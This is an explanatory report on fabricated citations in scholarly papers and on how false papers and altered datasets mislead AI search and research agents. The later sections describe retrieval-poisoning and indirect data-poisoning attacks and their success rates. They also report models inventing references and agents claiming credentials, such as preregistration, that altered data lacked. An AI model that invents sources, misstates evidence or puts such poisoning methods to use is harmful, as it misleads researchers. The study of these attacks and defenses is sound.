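| The cited paper is a fabrication | The green-light paper itself | Poorly, because somebody must first expose the paper |
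| The cited paper doesn't support the claim | A real study of light and alertness, cited as evidence about memory | Poorly, because somebody must read the paper |
| A journal has retracted the cited paper | A withdrawn sleep study, cited as if it were still good evidence | Well, for papers on a list of retractions |

Searching for a work's title usually settles whether it exists. Retraction Watch reports that one reader looked up the 14 references in a *Digestive Diseases and Sciences* article and found that 12 of the works did not exist.

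Retractions are easy to count because public lists record them. Science-Based Medicine's *Zombie Science* gives the example of a 2005 paper that had 667 citations, about half of them from after its retraction in 2010. Some of the later authors may have been warning readers about the paper, so a raw count overstates the problem. (Retracted papers can turn up in chatbot answers too.)

Researchers can't count references to fabricated papers until they know which papers are fabricated. The scientists who found 15 fake papers on SSRN started looking only because of an alert about a new citation. Even after fake papers are found, it can be unclear who benefits. One of the scientists, Liebel, told Retraction Watch that someone could automate fake citations to a colleague's work, which might make the colleague look dishonest.

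Citing real papers for claims they don't support may be the biggest problem of the four. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers this fault more common than citing nonexistent works and says that reliable ways to detect it are still being developed. Better software won't necessarily remove it. Tay tested 100 references from AI search tools built for academic work. These tools retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to verify each citation. They almost never invented a reference, but they could still cite a real paper for a claim it didn't support.

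### An audit of 111 million references

Zhao and colleagues carried out the largest audit of references to nonexistent works. It covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN (used mainly in the social sciences) and a 10 percent random sample of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical journal articles.

The audit checks only whether a work with the cited title exists. Software extracted the title from each reference and searched for it in a combined copy of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, allowing for small differences in spelling. This matched 95.1 percent of the references. Many of the rest cited web pages and other non-academic sources, which the researchers identified with a language model and excluded, leaving 2.33 percent unmatched. They then extracted the remaining titles more carefully and searched again, which reduced the unmatched share to 1.54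 percent.

Finally, they looked up the remaining references in Google Scholar. They accepted a reference if it clearly matched a record there or if several papers had cited a work with the same title. The second criterion is lenient, because a nonexistent work can pass once several papers have cited it.

Some references stay unmatched for innocent reasons, such as a garbled title or an obscure journal. The unmatched share was fairly stable through late 2022 and then rose sharply. Zhao and colleagues treat the earlier level as a baseline of ordinary errors and attribute the rise above it to language models. In outline, the number of fabricated references in a month is

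$$E = (u - b) \times R$$

where $u$ is the share of references that month with no match, $b$ is the baseline share, and $R$ is the number of references. On arXiv in August 2025, the excess $u - b$ was 0.39 percentage points and the estimate was 3,353 fabricated references. The two figures imply that arXiv papers contained about 860,000 references that month:

$$0.0039 \times 860{,}000 \approx 3{,}350$$

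The baseline can be any size, but the estimate assumes it would have stayed the same without AI. Suppose the baseline was 0.60 percent and the share in August was 0.99 percent. If ordinary errors had risen to 0.70 percent for reasons unrelated to AI, the true excess would be only 0.29 points, or about 2,500 references, instead of 0.39 points.

| Collection | Excess rate, August 2025 | Estimated fabricated references that month |
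|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

SSRN has by far the highest rate but adds little to the total, because the study had relatively few SSRN references for that month. The PubMed Central figure would require about three million references in a month, roughly ten times the number in the sample, so the researchers evidently scaled it up to the whole archive. PubMed Central makes up 64 percent of the August total, so most of the estimated fabricated references are in journal articles rather than preprints.

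The four August figures add up to 12,738. Zhao and colleagues estimated a total of 146,932 for 2025 by assuming that the trends continued to the end of the year. Because the last four months are a projection, this number is much less exact than it looks.

Most of the affected papers contain only a few unmatched references. On arXiv, the share of papers with no match for up to a tenth of their references rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with no match for at least half rose by only 0.1 points. We would expect this pattern if many authors accept some of a model's suggestions without checking them, but not if a few people were uploading entirely fake papers.

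Several results suggest that language models are the main cause. arXiv subfields with more signs of machine-written text also had more fabricated references (a correlation of 0.44). The same was true of individual papers. But the steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release and well after many researchers had started using chatbots for writing. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the delay reflects the later arrival of AI search and research assistants, which collect references automatically.

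### What moderators and journals catch

Zhao and colleagues also had access to 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv had rejected. By August 2025, an estimated 2.2 percent of the references in rejected manuscripts were fabricated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. (That implies about 0.49 percent for accepted papers, slightly above the 0.39 percent in the main results.) arXiv's moderators don't systematically check reference lists, so they probably rejected these manuscripts for other defects. Even so, an estimated 78.8 percent of the fabricated references submitted to arXiv got past moderation. arXiv has since threatened a one-year ban for authors whose papers show clear signs of unchecked AI output.

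Journals did little better at correcting the papers they published. The researchers found the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and 85.3 percent of the fabricated references were still there. This excludes preprints that journals rejected, so it doesn't show how many fabricated references journals stop altogether.

That number could be large. Joe Shockman told Naddaf and Quill that the reference checker sold by his company, Grounded AI, flags about ten times as many problematic citations in submissions as in published papers. Shockman has a commercial interest, but Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, also reported rejecting a quarter of some 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. Journals may reject many of the worst manuscripts and still leave the references in accepted papers largely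 unchecked.

A journal's prestige is only a rough guide to how many of its references are fabricated. In PubMed Central, the most influential tenth of journals had markedly fewer fabricated references, and the least influential tenth had markedly more. Among the journals in between, the rate varied from 0.11 to 0.24 percent with no clear trend.

### The Lancet audit

In their Lancet letter *Fabricated citations*, Topaz, Roguin and colleagues (2026) counted individual cases instead of estimating an excess. They examined nearly 2.5 million open-access papers that PubMed Central had received between January 2023 and February 2026. Of the papers' 125.6 million references, they checked the 97.1 million with a DOI or a PubMed number. They treated a reference as suspect if its identifier did not match the cited work and the title was missing from the major databases, then used software, a language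 model and human checkers to remove false alarms. Badalova and Mayr (2026) describe this method alongside that of Zhao and colleagues in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*.

This left 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), the rate rose from one paper in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The sharpest increase came in mid-2024, as it did in the other audit.

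The two audits show the same trend but very different rates. At about 51 references per paper, the Lancet team's rate for early 2026 is roughly one fabricated reference in 10,000, while Zhao and colleagues' rate for PubMed Central in August 2025 is about one in 370.

Much of the gap probably comes from the 28.5 million references without an identifier, which the Lancet team did not check. Publishers often add identifiers by looking up the cited work, and this lookup finds nothing if the work is invented. The Lancet audit could catch an invented title attached to another paper's DOI, but not one with no DOI. Practical Neurology lists this exclusion among the audit's limitations. It adds that Topaz and colleagues tested how many of the references they flagged were fabricated, but not how many fabricated references they missed.

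Zhao and colleagues' figure could also be too high, because a title search can mistake a mangled reference for an invented one. Guillaume Cabanac, who developed the Problematic Paper Screener, found himself cited in a dentistry journal. The cited work was one of his preprints, but the reference gave only a similar title, which a strict title search might not have matched. It also named *Nature* as the journal, and its DOI did not lead to the preprint. One of the dentistry paper's co-authors blamed a language model's suggestion, and the dentistry journal corrected the reference in March 2026.

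A third measurement helps judge between the two. Naddaf and Quill's team at *Nature* worked with Grounded AI to screen more than 4,000 publications from 2025, sampled at random from five large publishers. They checked the 100 most suspicious by hand and found at least one invalid reference in 65 of them; 22 were fine, and 13 remained unclear. Those 65 are about one in 62 of the publications screened, and there may be more among those that nobody checked by hand. If the rate holds for all 7 million or so scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 contain an invalid reference.

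*Nature*'s rate is over seven times the Lancet team's rate for the same year. It is close to the lower end of Zhao and colleagues' results, in which the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose by 2 to 23 percentage points, depending on the collection. The samples cover different fields, so the rates should not match exactly. Still, the Lancet count looks well below the true number.

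Neither audit can show that a model invented any particular reference. Topaz and colleagues name paper mills and deliberate misconduct as other possible causes.

### Conference papers

Some of the best hand-checked evidence comes from computer science, where conferences publish much of the important research. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined all 17,842 papers from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Software flagged 4,104 references whose titles had no close match in any database, and the researchers then searched for each cited work. They confirmed that 20 papers from 2024 (0.28 percent) and 275 from 2025 (2.59 percent) cited works that do not exist. At the most recent conference, EMNLP 2025, the share of such papers was 3.7 percent.

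Sakai and colleagues confirmed a fabricated reference in only a tenth of the 2,950 papers with flagged references. They confirmed one in about 5 percent of the papers with a single flag, but in 77 percent of those with four or more. Software seldom misreads four references in the same paper, though it may easily misread one.

In *Testing Our Foundations*, a paper due to appear at a conference in February 2027, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) selected 464 suspicious references from the 113,588 in computing education papers since 2021. They confirmed 30 as fabricated, all in papers from 2025 or 2026. At the field's largest conference, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

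Seventeen of the 30 references combined a real title with at least some invented authors. The audit by Zhao and colleagues would have missed these because the titles exist. Zhao and colleagues consider such cases relatively minor, yet they make up the majority of this sample. However, Denny and colleagues deliberately searched for references with the wrong authors, so their sample can't show how common these are in general.

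Some fabricated references are so crude that nobody can have read them. The detection company GPTZero found over 100 nonexistent references in papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) sorted 100 of them by type, and two had the placeholder "Firstname Lastname" where the author's name should be. The problem has continued despite the publicity. According to Badalova and Mayr, final checks at ACL 2026 found citations to nonexistent works in more than 100 accepted papers.

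### How a nonexistent work gets an index entry

A fabricated reference becomes harder to recognize when a search index gives the nonexistent work its own entry. Tay, in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, explains how this happens on Google Scholar. The index extracts the references from each paper and tries to match them to works it contains. When it finds no match, it may create an entry from the reference alone. The entry is labeled "CITATION" and has no abstract and usually no link to a text, but it collects citations like any other entry.

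Citation-only entries have a legitimate use, since a book from 1950 with no digital copy should still get credit when people cite it. Google Scholar has no simple way to distinguish that book from a work a model made up. Tay suspects that several papers must cite a work before it gets an entry.

Suppose a chatbot invents a study titled "Green Light and Recall in Older Adults," and three papers cite it. A student who comes across the title searches Google Scholar, finds an entry with three citations and concludes that the study is real. But Google Scholar created the entry from those three references, so it isn't independent evidence that the study exists. If the student cites the study too, the next person to check will see four citations.

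Asking a chatbot to check a reference can fail in the same way. Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT, then running on GPT-5.2 Instant, to find a nonexistent paper. It replied that the paper existed and pointed to a web page from a journal that had cited it. A paid version with more reasoning sometimes found a social media post exposing the paper as fake, but its answers varied with the wording of the question. Those models are about a year old, and current ones may do better, though they would find the same misleading pages.

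Zhao and colleagues found that references matching no real work, but already listed on Google Scholar as citation-only entries, have risen steeply since 2024 in all four of their collections. Sakai and colleagues give the example of "Distraction-based attack prompts," which is supposedly from the proceedings of ACL 2024. The proceedings contain no such paper, yet it has a Google Scholar entry and other papers cite it. An author could have copied the reference from Google Scholar without using AI, so Sakai and colleagues argue that a fabricated reference alone should not lead to immediate penalties.

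OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar don't appear to create entries for unmatched references, but they can mistakenly match a fabricated reference to a real paper with a similar title, which then gains an undeserved citation. This could favor famous researchers. When the names in fabricated arXiv references matched real people, those people had 69 percent more publications and 58 percent more citations than researchers named in comparable real references.

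### "Education governance and datafication"

In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, Williamson (2026), who edits an academic journal, writes that in December 2025 he received a manuscript citing an article of his that he had never written. The reference was to "Education governance and datafication", dated 2021, in the *European Educational Research Journal*, and it gave a volume, an issue and page numbers. Williamson writes that he had published in that journal and had worked on all three topics in the title.

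A web search found the same title with a different year and journal, and with Nelli Piattoeva as a second author. Williamson had written with Piattoeva before, but they had not written this work together. Google Scholar had a citation-only entry for it, with 43 citations.

Tay noticed that some of the citing papers were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, so a chatbot may not have invented the reference. People may have created it by confusing two real works, since Williamson and Piattoeva had published on related subjects in 2019 and 2020. Alternatively, the dates may be wrong, because the citing papers were in very poor sources. The versions of the reference that Williamson describes are dated 2021 and 2022, so no genuine paper from 2019 could have cited either of them.

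Some of the 43 citations may have arisen independently, without authors copying one another. Spennemann argues, in a paper summarized by Digital Humanities Now's *Editors' Choice*, that such references are predictable combinations of real authors, journals, dates and keywords. Different people could therefore get the same nonexistent article from a chatbot, much as Claude kept producing the name Elena Vasquez. Deleting the Google Scholar entry would help if authors are copying it, but it would not stop models from inventing the article again.

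Nonexistent works can spread without AI. In *The mystery of the phantom reference*, Harzing (2017) describes how the publisher Elsevier made up an article about the art of writing a scientific article, just to show authors how to format a reference. Nearly 400 articles in the Web of Science, a selective commercial index, cited it. By Harzing's 2019 update, it had over 500 citations.

### Reference checkers that find false faults

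Software that looks for fabricated references also makes mistakes. In January 2026, Kemal İlter reported that 17.0 percent of the references in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced. After a reader asked how the figures fitted together, İlter repeated the audit and withdrew the result. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) puts the share of fabricated references in the same papers at 0.14 percent, or 13 of 9,012.

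The first audit had extracted the references from PDF files, where spaces between words often disappear. A DOI could then run into the next word, and when the combined string failed to open, the program recorded the DOI as invented. It also counted pieces of tables as references. None of the 939 references it had labeled phantoms was fabricated. Software could verify 652 of them as real works, and 208 matched nothing in the papers' reference lists.

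The first audit had also missed all 13 real fabrications. Nine were in papers from which it had extracted no references. For the second audit, İlter used the source files that authors upload to arXiv, which avoids most of these errors, and checked the doubtful cases by hand.

Nine of the 13 were what İlter calls chimeric references, which combine parts of real works into a citation for a work that doesn't exist. One cites Self-Refine, a real 2023 paper, with the correct arXiv number but invented authors and extra words in the title. A checker that only looks up the arXiv number would approve it.

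İlter's rate is well below the 0.39 percent that Zhao and colleagues estimate for arXiv, although one might expect surveys about language models to have a higher rate than average. But 11 of the 13 fabrications were in two papers, so a different sample of 50 papers could easily have given a much higher or lower rate.

Badalova and Mayr tested five current checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had verified by hand that 71 were sound and 33 had serious problems, such as a wrong title or DOI.

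| Checker | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) | Problem references missed (of 33) |
|---|---|---|
| CheckIfExist | 34 | 2 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 20 | 15 |
| Hallucinator | 28 | 4 |
| HalRef | 53 | 9 |
| RefChecker | 36 | 1 |

RefChecker missed only one problem but flagged half of the sound references. At those rates, a publisher that checked 10,000 references, 30 of them fabricated, would catch 29 and get about 5,000 false alarms. Three documents are too few to establish a general error rate, and the tools may do better with cleaner input. But someone would still have to check the flagged references before accusing an author.

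Zhao and colleagues designed their audit so that it doesn't depend on verdicts about single references. Their software must misread some references too, especially in the 39 percent of arXiv papers where it had to use PDFs. But it would have made similar mistakes with papers from 2021, so the baseline already includes them. A fault in one extraction program also would not explain the rise, because it appears in all four collections and the researchers obtained the references in different ways. For example, bioRxiv supplied its own structured files, while the SSRN references came from Crossref.

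The subtraction would give the wrong answer if ordinary errors had become more common since 2022. This could happen because recent papers cite recent work, which a stored copy of an index may not yet contain, though the final search of Google Scholar should find most of it. Ordinary errors are also unlikely to explain the whole rise, given the results of the hand-checked studies. Sakai and colleagues confirmed over ten times as many affected papers in 2025 as in 2024, and Denny and colleagues found no fabricated references from before 2025.

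## False papers and datasets in AI retrieval

When someone asks an AI search tool a question, software chooses the sources and a language model reads them. The user sees only an answer and perhaps a few links, whereas someone who finds a fake paper on Google Scholar can read it before believing it. A false paper can do harm through AI search only if the software selects it and the model uses it in the answer.

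### How retrieval ranks documents

The vectors that a retrieval system uses to match passages to a question come from a neural network called an encoder. Developers train it so that a question and the passages that answer it get vectors pointing in similar directions. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\text{similarity}(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\|q\|\,\|d\|}$$

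Here $q$ is the vector for the question and $d$ is the vector for a passage. Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. A question at (3, 4) and a passage at (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while the same question and a passage at (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. The software sorts the passages by similarity and gives the model the top few. Many systems also count matching words, and an AI agent may search several times with different wording.

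A retrieval system's relevance score doesn't depend on whether a passage is true. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) argues that these systems rank passages by relevance to the question, when a scientist needs to know the state of the evidence. If a user asks whether green light improves memory, the closest match may well be an abstract reporting that it does. A failed replication might describe the same subject in different words and rank lower. Chauhan also suggests that AI research systems could exaggerate the literature's bias toward positive results by a factor of 2.18, but that number comes from multiplying three assumed values.

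*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions that a false document must meet to change an answer. Under the retrieval condition, the document must rank high enough for the software to pass it to the model. Under the generation condition, the model must produce the false answer when given the document. If the model receives only the top five passages, a persuasive fake ranked sixth has no effect. An implausible fake ranked first also has no effect if the model does not use it.

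Both conditions are easier to meet on a rare topic. Suppose a system passes five passages to the model, and the collection contains two invented papers that match their questions equally well. One is the man's green-light paper and the other is about caffeine.

| Rank | Green light and word recall | Score | Caffeine and sleep | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **The man's invented paper** | 0.86 | Genuine caffeine study | 0.93 |
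| 2 | **The student's article repeating his figure** | 0.79 | Genuine caffeine study | 0.91 |
| 3 | Genuine study of light and alertness | 0.64 | Genuine caffeine study | 0.90 |
| 4 | Genuine study of bedroom lighting | 0.58 | Genuine caffeine study | 0.89 |
| 5 | Genuine study of word lists | 0.51 | Genuine caffeine study | 0.88 |
| 6 | Not passed to the model | | **Invented caffeine paper** | 0.86 |

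The model never receives the invented caffeine paper. Only two passages answer the question about green light. Both contain the man's figure, and no other passage contradicts it.

More generally, suppose $n$ genuine papers match a question as well as the false one does, so that their order is a matter of chance. If the model receives $k$ passages, the false paper is among them with probability

$$\min\left(1, \frac{k}{n+1}\right)$$

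If an AI system retrieves five passages and each paper on the topic is equally likely to supply one, a false paper is certain to be retrieved when there are four genuine papers, but has only a 5 percent chance when there are 99. Someone can raise that chance by wording the false paper to match likely questions. Few people ask about rare topics, so a false paper on one may mislead most of those who ask but still mislead few people in total.

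### Machine-written text in the rankings

The man's paper might also rank higher because a machine wrote it. In early tests, the programs that do this ranking, called retrievers, tended to place machine-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning. Researchers call this source bias.

In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) reproduced the bias toward LLM-generated text and looked for its cause. One test used SciFact, which pairs scientific claims with relevant abstracts, plus a copy of each abstract rewritten by a language model. The retriever Contriever initially ranked a relevant human-written abstract first for 27.7 percent of the claims and a rewritten one first for 22.7 percent. After further training on MS MARCO, a large collection of web searches with passages that people had marked as relevant, the figures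 were 24.0 and 31.0 percent. The preference had reversed, so it came from the training and is not built into this kind of search.

In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets and reached a similar conclusion. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels like those in MS MARCO favored machine-written text on every dataset, although nine of the 70 differences were not statistically significant. General-purpose embedding models, which turn text into vectors for many uses, had no consistent preference.

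The effect varied a lot between collections. The five retrievers gave machine-written passages 52 to 54 percent of the weight in the top five results on SCIDOCS, a collection of scientific papers, and 57 to 67 percent on a collection of COVID-19 research. Higher ranks count for more in this measure, and 50 percent would be neutral.

Huang and colleagues think the retrievers learn a shortcut. Passages that people mark as relevant tend to be more fluent and predictable than the rest, as does machine-written text. A retriever can therefore learn to score passages on style as well as meaning. But predictability alone can't explain much, since its correlation with the retrieval scores was never stronger than −0.033. Xion and Nejdl tested this explanation in a different way and also found little support for it.

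Both studies compared passages with the same meaning, so they show that wording can raise a paper's ranking, not that retrievers rank papers higher for being false. The advantage of AI-written text would also be smaller in a collection where most of the honest papers were also written with a model's help. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that this is already true of recent biomedical research.

### Planted passages

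Zou and colleagues tested whether an attacker could deliberately meet both conditions. They chose a wrong answer to each question in a set and added five false texts per question to a collection of about 2.7 million genuine ones. The simulated attacker could not see the collection, the retriever or the model. With questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, the system gave the chosen wrong answer 97 percent of the time.

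Five false texts among 2.7 million can affect an answer because the model receives only the top-ranked passages. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that PoisonedRAG works only when the retrieved passages include more false texts than texts with the correct answer. The green-light example meets this condition because none of its retrieved passages has the correct answer.

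The models in the 2024 experiments included GPT-4 and Llama 2. *DenialRAG* (2026) compares five attacks on four cheaper models and four frontier ones, and every attack was less effective on the frontier models. Its own single-document attack succeeded in 52.3 percent of tests with GPT-4o, 69.3 percent with GPT-5.2 and 39.7 percent with GPT-5.5, so newer models are not always more resistant.

Stronger models may resist false passages because they know more and can reject those that contradict what they have learned. This helps with questions such as who runs a well-known company. It would not help much with the green-light paper, because nobody has run the experiment it describes, so no model can have learned the result.

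*Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports success rates from 46.7 percent with GPT-5.3 to 93.3 percent with Llama 4. Each model had only 15 tests, so the GPT-5.3 figure represents seven successes, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 25 to 70 percent.

How well a retrieval system resists false passages depends on its design as well as its model. *Architecture Matters* (2026) compares several ways of organizing retrieval, all with GPT-5-mini. One design was more robust than the others, possibly because it gave the model more genuine passages per question, which diluted the false ones. An operator could get the same benefit on a widely covered topic by passing more passages to the model, but a rare topic may have no more genuine passages to pass.

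Success rates like these can also mislead people who are choosing a defense. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, compared answers to the same questions with and without planted text, and with and without a defense. The defenses prevented some attacks but also produced the attacker's answer where it would not otherwise have appeared. For example, if an attack changes 60 of 100 answers, and a defense prevents 30 of those changes but causes 10 new ones, the success rate falls from 60 to 40 percent without showing that the defense caused 10 errors.

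Dahal and Xiong also distinguish mentioning a claim from endorsing it. A chatbot might answer that one unreviewed paper reports an 18 percent improvement that nobody has confirmed. A program that only searches for "18 percent" would count this sensible answer as a successful attack.

### Models that search for themselves

Many AI tools now run their own searches and decide which results to open. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tested models that do this on an artificial web of 15,476 articles on 77 sites. The articles described invented organizations and events, so the models could not rely on memory. In half the tests, the researchers put one false article at the top of the first page of search results.

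| Model | Correct without the false article | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

The models could run more searches, and several genuine articles supported each correct answer. But GPT-5 did hardly any extra checking when the false article was present, using its search and reading tools an average of 6.61 times per question, compared with 6.45 without it. The models also stayed confident when they were wrong. Having many genuine articles on a topic therefore gives little protection if the model relies on the top result.

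People using the same search tool answered 98 percent of the questions correctly without the false article and 93 percent with it. The sample of questions was small, but the result shows that a careful reader could find the right answers.

These models are all more than a year old, and the researchers gave them no special instructions for comparing sources, so current products may do better. The researchers also gave the false article an unusual advantage by writing it for the question and guaranteeing it first place. An ordinary bad paper would have to reach first place on its own, which is most likely on a subject with few genuine papers.

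### Source quality and repetition

A model could limit the effect of false papers and datasets by giving less weight to weak sources. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested whether models do this. They gave 13 open-weight models (which anyone can download) pairs of tables, each labeled with its source. The tables in each pair disagreed about a fictional person, place or organization, and the researchers asked the models which value was correct.

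Eleven of the 13 models favored government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. They also tended to favor newspapers with more readers and accounts with more followers. This could work against an unknown author, but also help a bad paper that has become popular.

When one social media user's table appeared twice, the ranking reversed and all 13 models favored it over the government's table. Showing the user's table twice instead of once shifted the models' answer probabilities by an average of 30 percentage points. Identical tables from two different users shifted them by 34 points, but a single table listing both users as its sources shifted them by only 6. The models were therefore responding mostly to repeated text rather than to the number of people who supported the claim.

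A retrieval system could easily produce this kind of repetition by accident. It might collect two Zenodo versions of the green-light paper and a copy from another website, all with the same abstract. Removing exact duplicates would help, but the student's article would remain, because it repeats the figure in different words.

Telling the models to ignore repetition reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues reduced it more, by up to 79.2 percent, when they both gave one small model extra training and instructed it to consider credibility.

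The main tests required models to choose between two answers without reasoning through the evidence, and all the models were fairly old. A current model with time to reason might detect that two tables came from the same account, but it would be harder to detect that three differently worded papers all took their number from a fourth.

### Altered datasets and research agents

AI research agents can download data and run their own analyses, so a false dataset can mislead them even if no paper makes a false claim. *Distributed Denial of Science* (Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) studies this risk and calls it indirect data poisoning, because the attacker never has access to the agent and only uploads a file that it might find. According to the paper, nobody has yet observed this outside experiments.

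The study covered five topics:

- discrimination in hiring
- immigration and fertility rates in Europe
- racial disparities in traffic stops in Philadelphia
- the safety of self-driving cars and human drivers in California
- the effect of generative AI on people's motivation

For each topic, the researchers made two altered versions of genuine data, both with misleading documentation. One version contradicted the original data's finding, and the other exaggerated it or pushed the result the opposite way. One member of the team altered the data while another independently wrote the research requests, none of which mentioned a particular dataset.

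The researchers tested three agents: Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7), OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5) and Google's Gemini CLI (running Gemini 3.1 Pro). Each topic had three requests, ranging from one neutral sentence to a detailed call for critical analysis. They ran every combination five times, for a total of 450 runs (3 × 5 × 2 × 3 × 5).

The agents downloaded the altered dataset in 84.22 percent of the runs. In 49.56 percent, the attack fully succeeded, with false results reaching the agent's statistics or conclusions without a caveat. In another 9.78 percent, the false results came with a caveat or the agent noticed part of the problem. The attack worked about equally well in both directions.

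| Agent | Attack fully succeeded | Agent flagged a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | 62.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Code | 55.3% | 4.7% |
| Codex | 31.3% | 11.3% |
| All runs | 49.6% | 6.0% |

Even the 6 percent figure overstates how often the agents recognized an attack. They identified deliberate manipulation in only four of the 27 flagged runs and attributed the problem in the other 23 to an error in methods or reporting.

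The rate of full success ranged from 35.6 percent on self-driving cars to 68.9 percent on AI and motivation. Gyevnár and colleagues suggest that the agents had weaker expectations about motivation, a newer subject with disputed findings. Some of the requests about self-driving cars also included instructions for the agents to question how companies and agencies report accidents.

More critical requests reduced the share of runs with a false conclusion, from 61.3 percent with the neutral sentence to 26.7 percent with the most critical request. Most of this improvement came after agents had downloaded the altered data, when they set it aside as unsuitable or drew more cautious conclusions. Gyevnár and colleagues emphasize that agents given the critical request were less likely to download the data, but the download rate fell only from 90.7 to 76.7 percent. If agents had trusted the downloaded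 data as often as before, about 52 percent of runs would still have ended in a false conclusion. Agents rarely suspected tampering, whichever request they received.

Some agents claimed that the altered data had credentials it lacked. One described a dataset as preregistered, meaning that researchers had publicly recorded their plan before the study. Others also found the genuine dataset, but repeated criticisms of its methods from the false documentation. Finding both versions therefore did not ensure that an agent would choose the right one.

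The study tested datasets, so its success rates can't be applied to papers. An agent can compare a paper's stated conclusion with other papers, but when a dataset has been altered, the agent calculates the false result itself, which could make that result look like independent evidence.

The download rate also depends on an artificial setup. To avoid spreading false data, the researchers kept the files in private repositories on four real platforms and changed the platforms' responses so that the repositories looked public to the agents. They also told the agents to try a search tool built for those platforms before searching the wider internet. In spot checks without this instruction, agents still looked for datasets, but that doesn't show they would have found the altered ones. On the open web, links from other sites could push the genuine data higher in search results, and a platform might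 remove the false copy.

All five topics are socially contested, and an agent might have firmer expectations about chemistry or medicine. A language model scored the runs, but its scores agreed well with a researcher's on a random sample of 45.

### The provenance audit

Gyevnár and colleagues ran another 450 tests with the neutral requests. In 150, the agents worked as before. In another 150, extra instructions described the agent as an honest, rigorous and critical scientist. In the remaining 150, the agents had these extra instructions and also carried out a provenance audit, a set of checks on where data came from and whether they are plausible.

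To audit the dataset, the agent looks for credible papers that use it, other signs of use such as downloads, and simple statistical anomalies. It also compares the dataset with related ones and considers whether someone may have manipulated it on purpose.

| | No safeguard | Scientist instructions | Scientist instructions and audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent used the altered data | 86.0% | 80.7% | 40.0% |
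| False results reached the report, with or without a caveat | 77.3% | 55.3% | 8.7% |
| Agent flagged a problem | 8.0% | 30.7% | 77.3% |

With the scientist instructions alone, the attack still fully succeeded in 16.67 percent of runs, but with the audit it fully succeeded in none of 150. The agents used the altered data in 60 of the audited runs. In 13 audited runs, false results reached the report with a caveat or partial warning, so a reader who skipped the caveat could still be misled. Given the number of runs, the true rate of full success with the audit could be as high as about 2 percent.

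The audit had few false alarms. In three cases it advised against using a genuine dataset, each time because of real anomalies in the data.

Disagreement with related datasets was the best predictor of a high risk rating, followed by statistical anomalies. This is partly because the agents produced the rating by combining the results of the five checks. If comparison with related datasets is as useful as it seems, the audit should be weakest on rare topics. For example, if someone invented data on forty people sleeping under green lamps, the agents would have no genuine green-light dataset to compare it with.

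The people who altered the data also weren't trying to pass this audit. Gyevnár and colleagues acknowledge that more advanced attackers might require further measures.

### Retracted papers in AI answers

Researchers can use retracted papers to test how commercial AI tools handle unreliable research that nobody planted for an experiment. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (2026), Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues asked nine free tools about 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. For each paper, they requested an overview of its topic, relevant articles and a summary, then asked whether the paper had been retracted and why.

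ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight of the papers. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, three tools designed for research, did not do so for any paper. When asked about a topic, the nine tools recommended or described a retracted paper without a warning in 43 of 135 cases, or 32 percent. The number ranged from two of 15 for Microsoft Copilot to eight of 15 for SciSpace.

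Ten of the 15 papers were the most cited retracted papers in Retraction Watch's records, so they were unusually likely to come up. An obscure retracted paper might appear much less often. The scoring was also strict, because an answer that called a paper "controversial" without mentioning the retraction counted as wrong.

In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) used the conclusions of 93 retracted stem-cell papers to write questions, such as which study had reached a particular finding. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on retracted papers and did not mention the retraction in more than a third of those. Because the questions pointed directly at the papers, the study shows how often ChatGPT-4o warned users, not how often it would cite such papers in ordinary use. DeepSeek relied on a retracted paper only once, but it invented references in 82 of its 93 answers.

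A model can't reliably recognize a retracted article from memory. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three offline models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. In 82 to 88 percent of cases, the models wrongly reported that the article had not been retracted. They made only 28 false claims of retraction among 34,070 sound articles.

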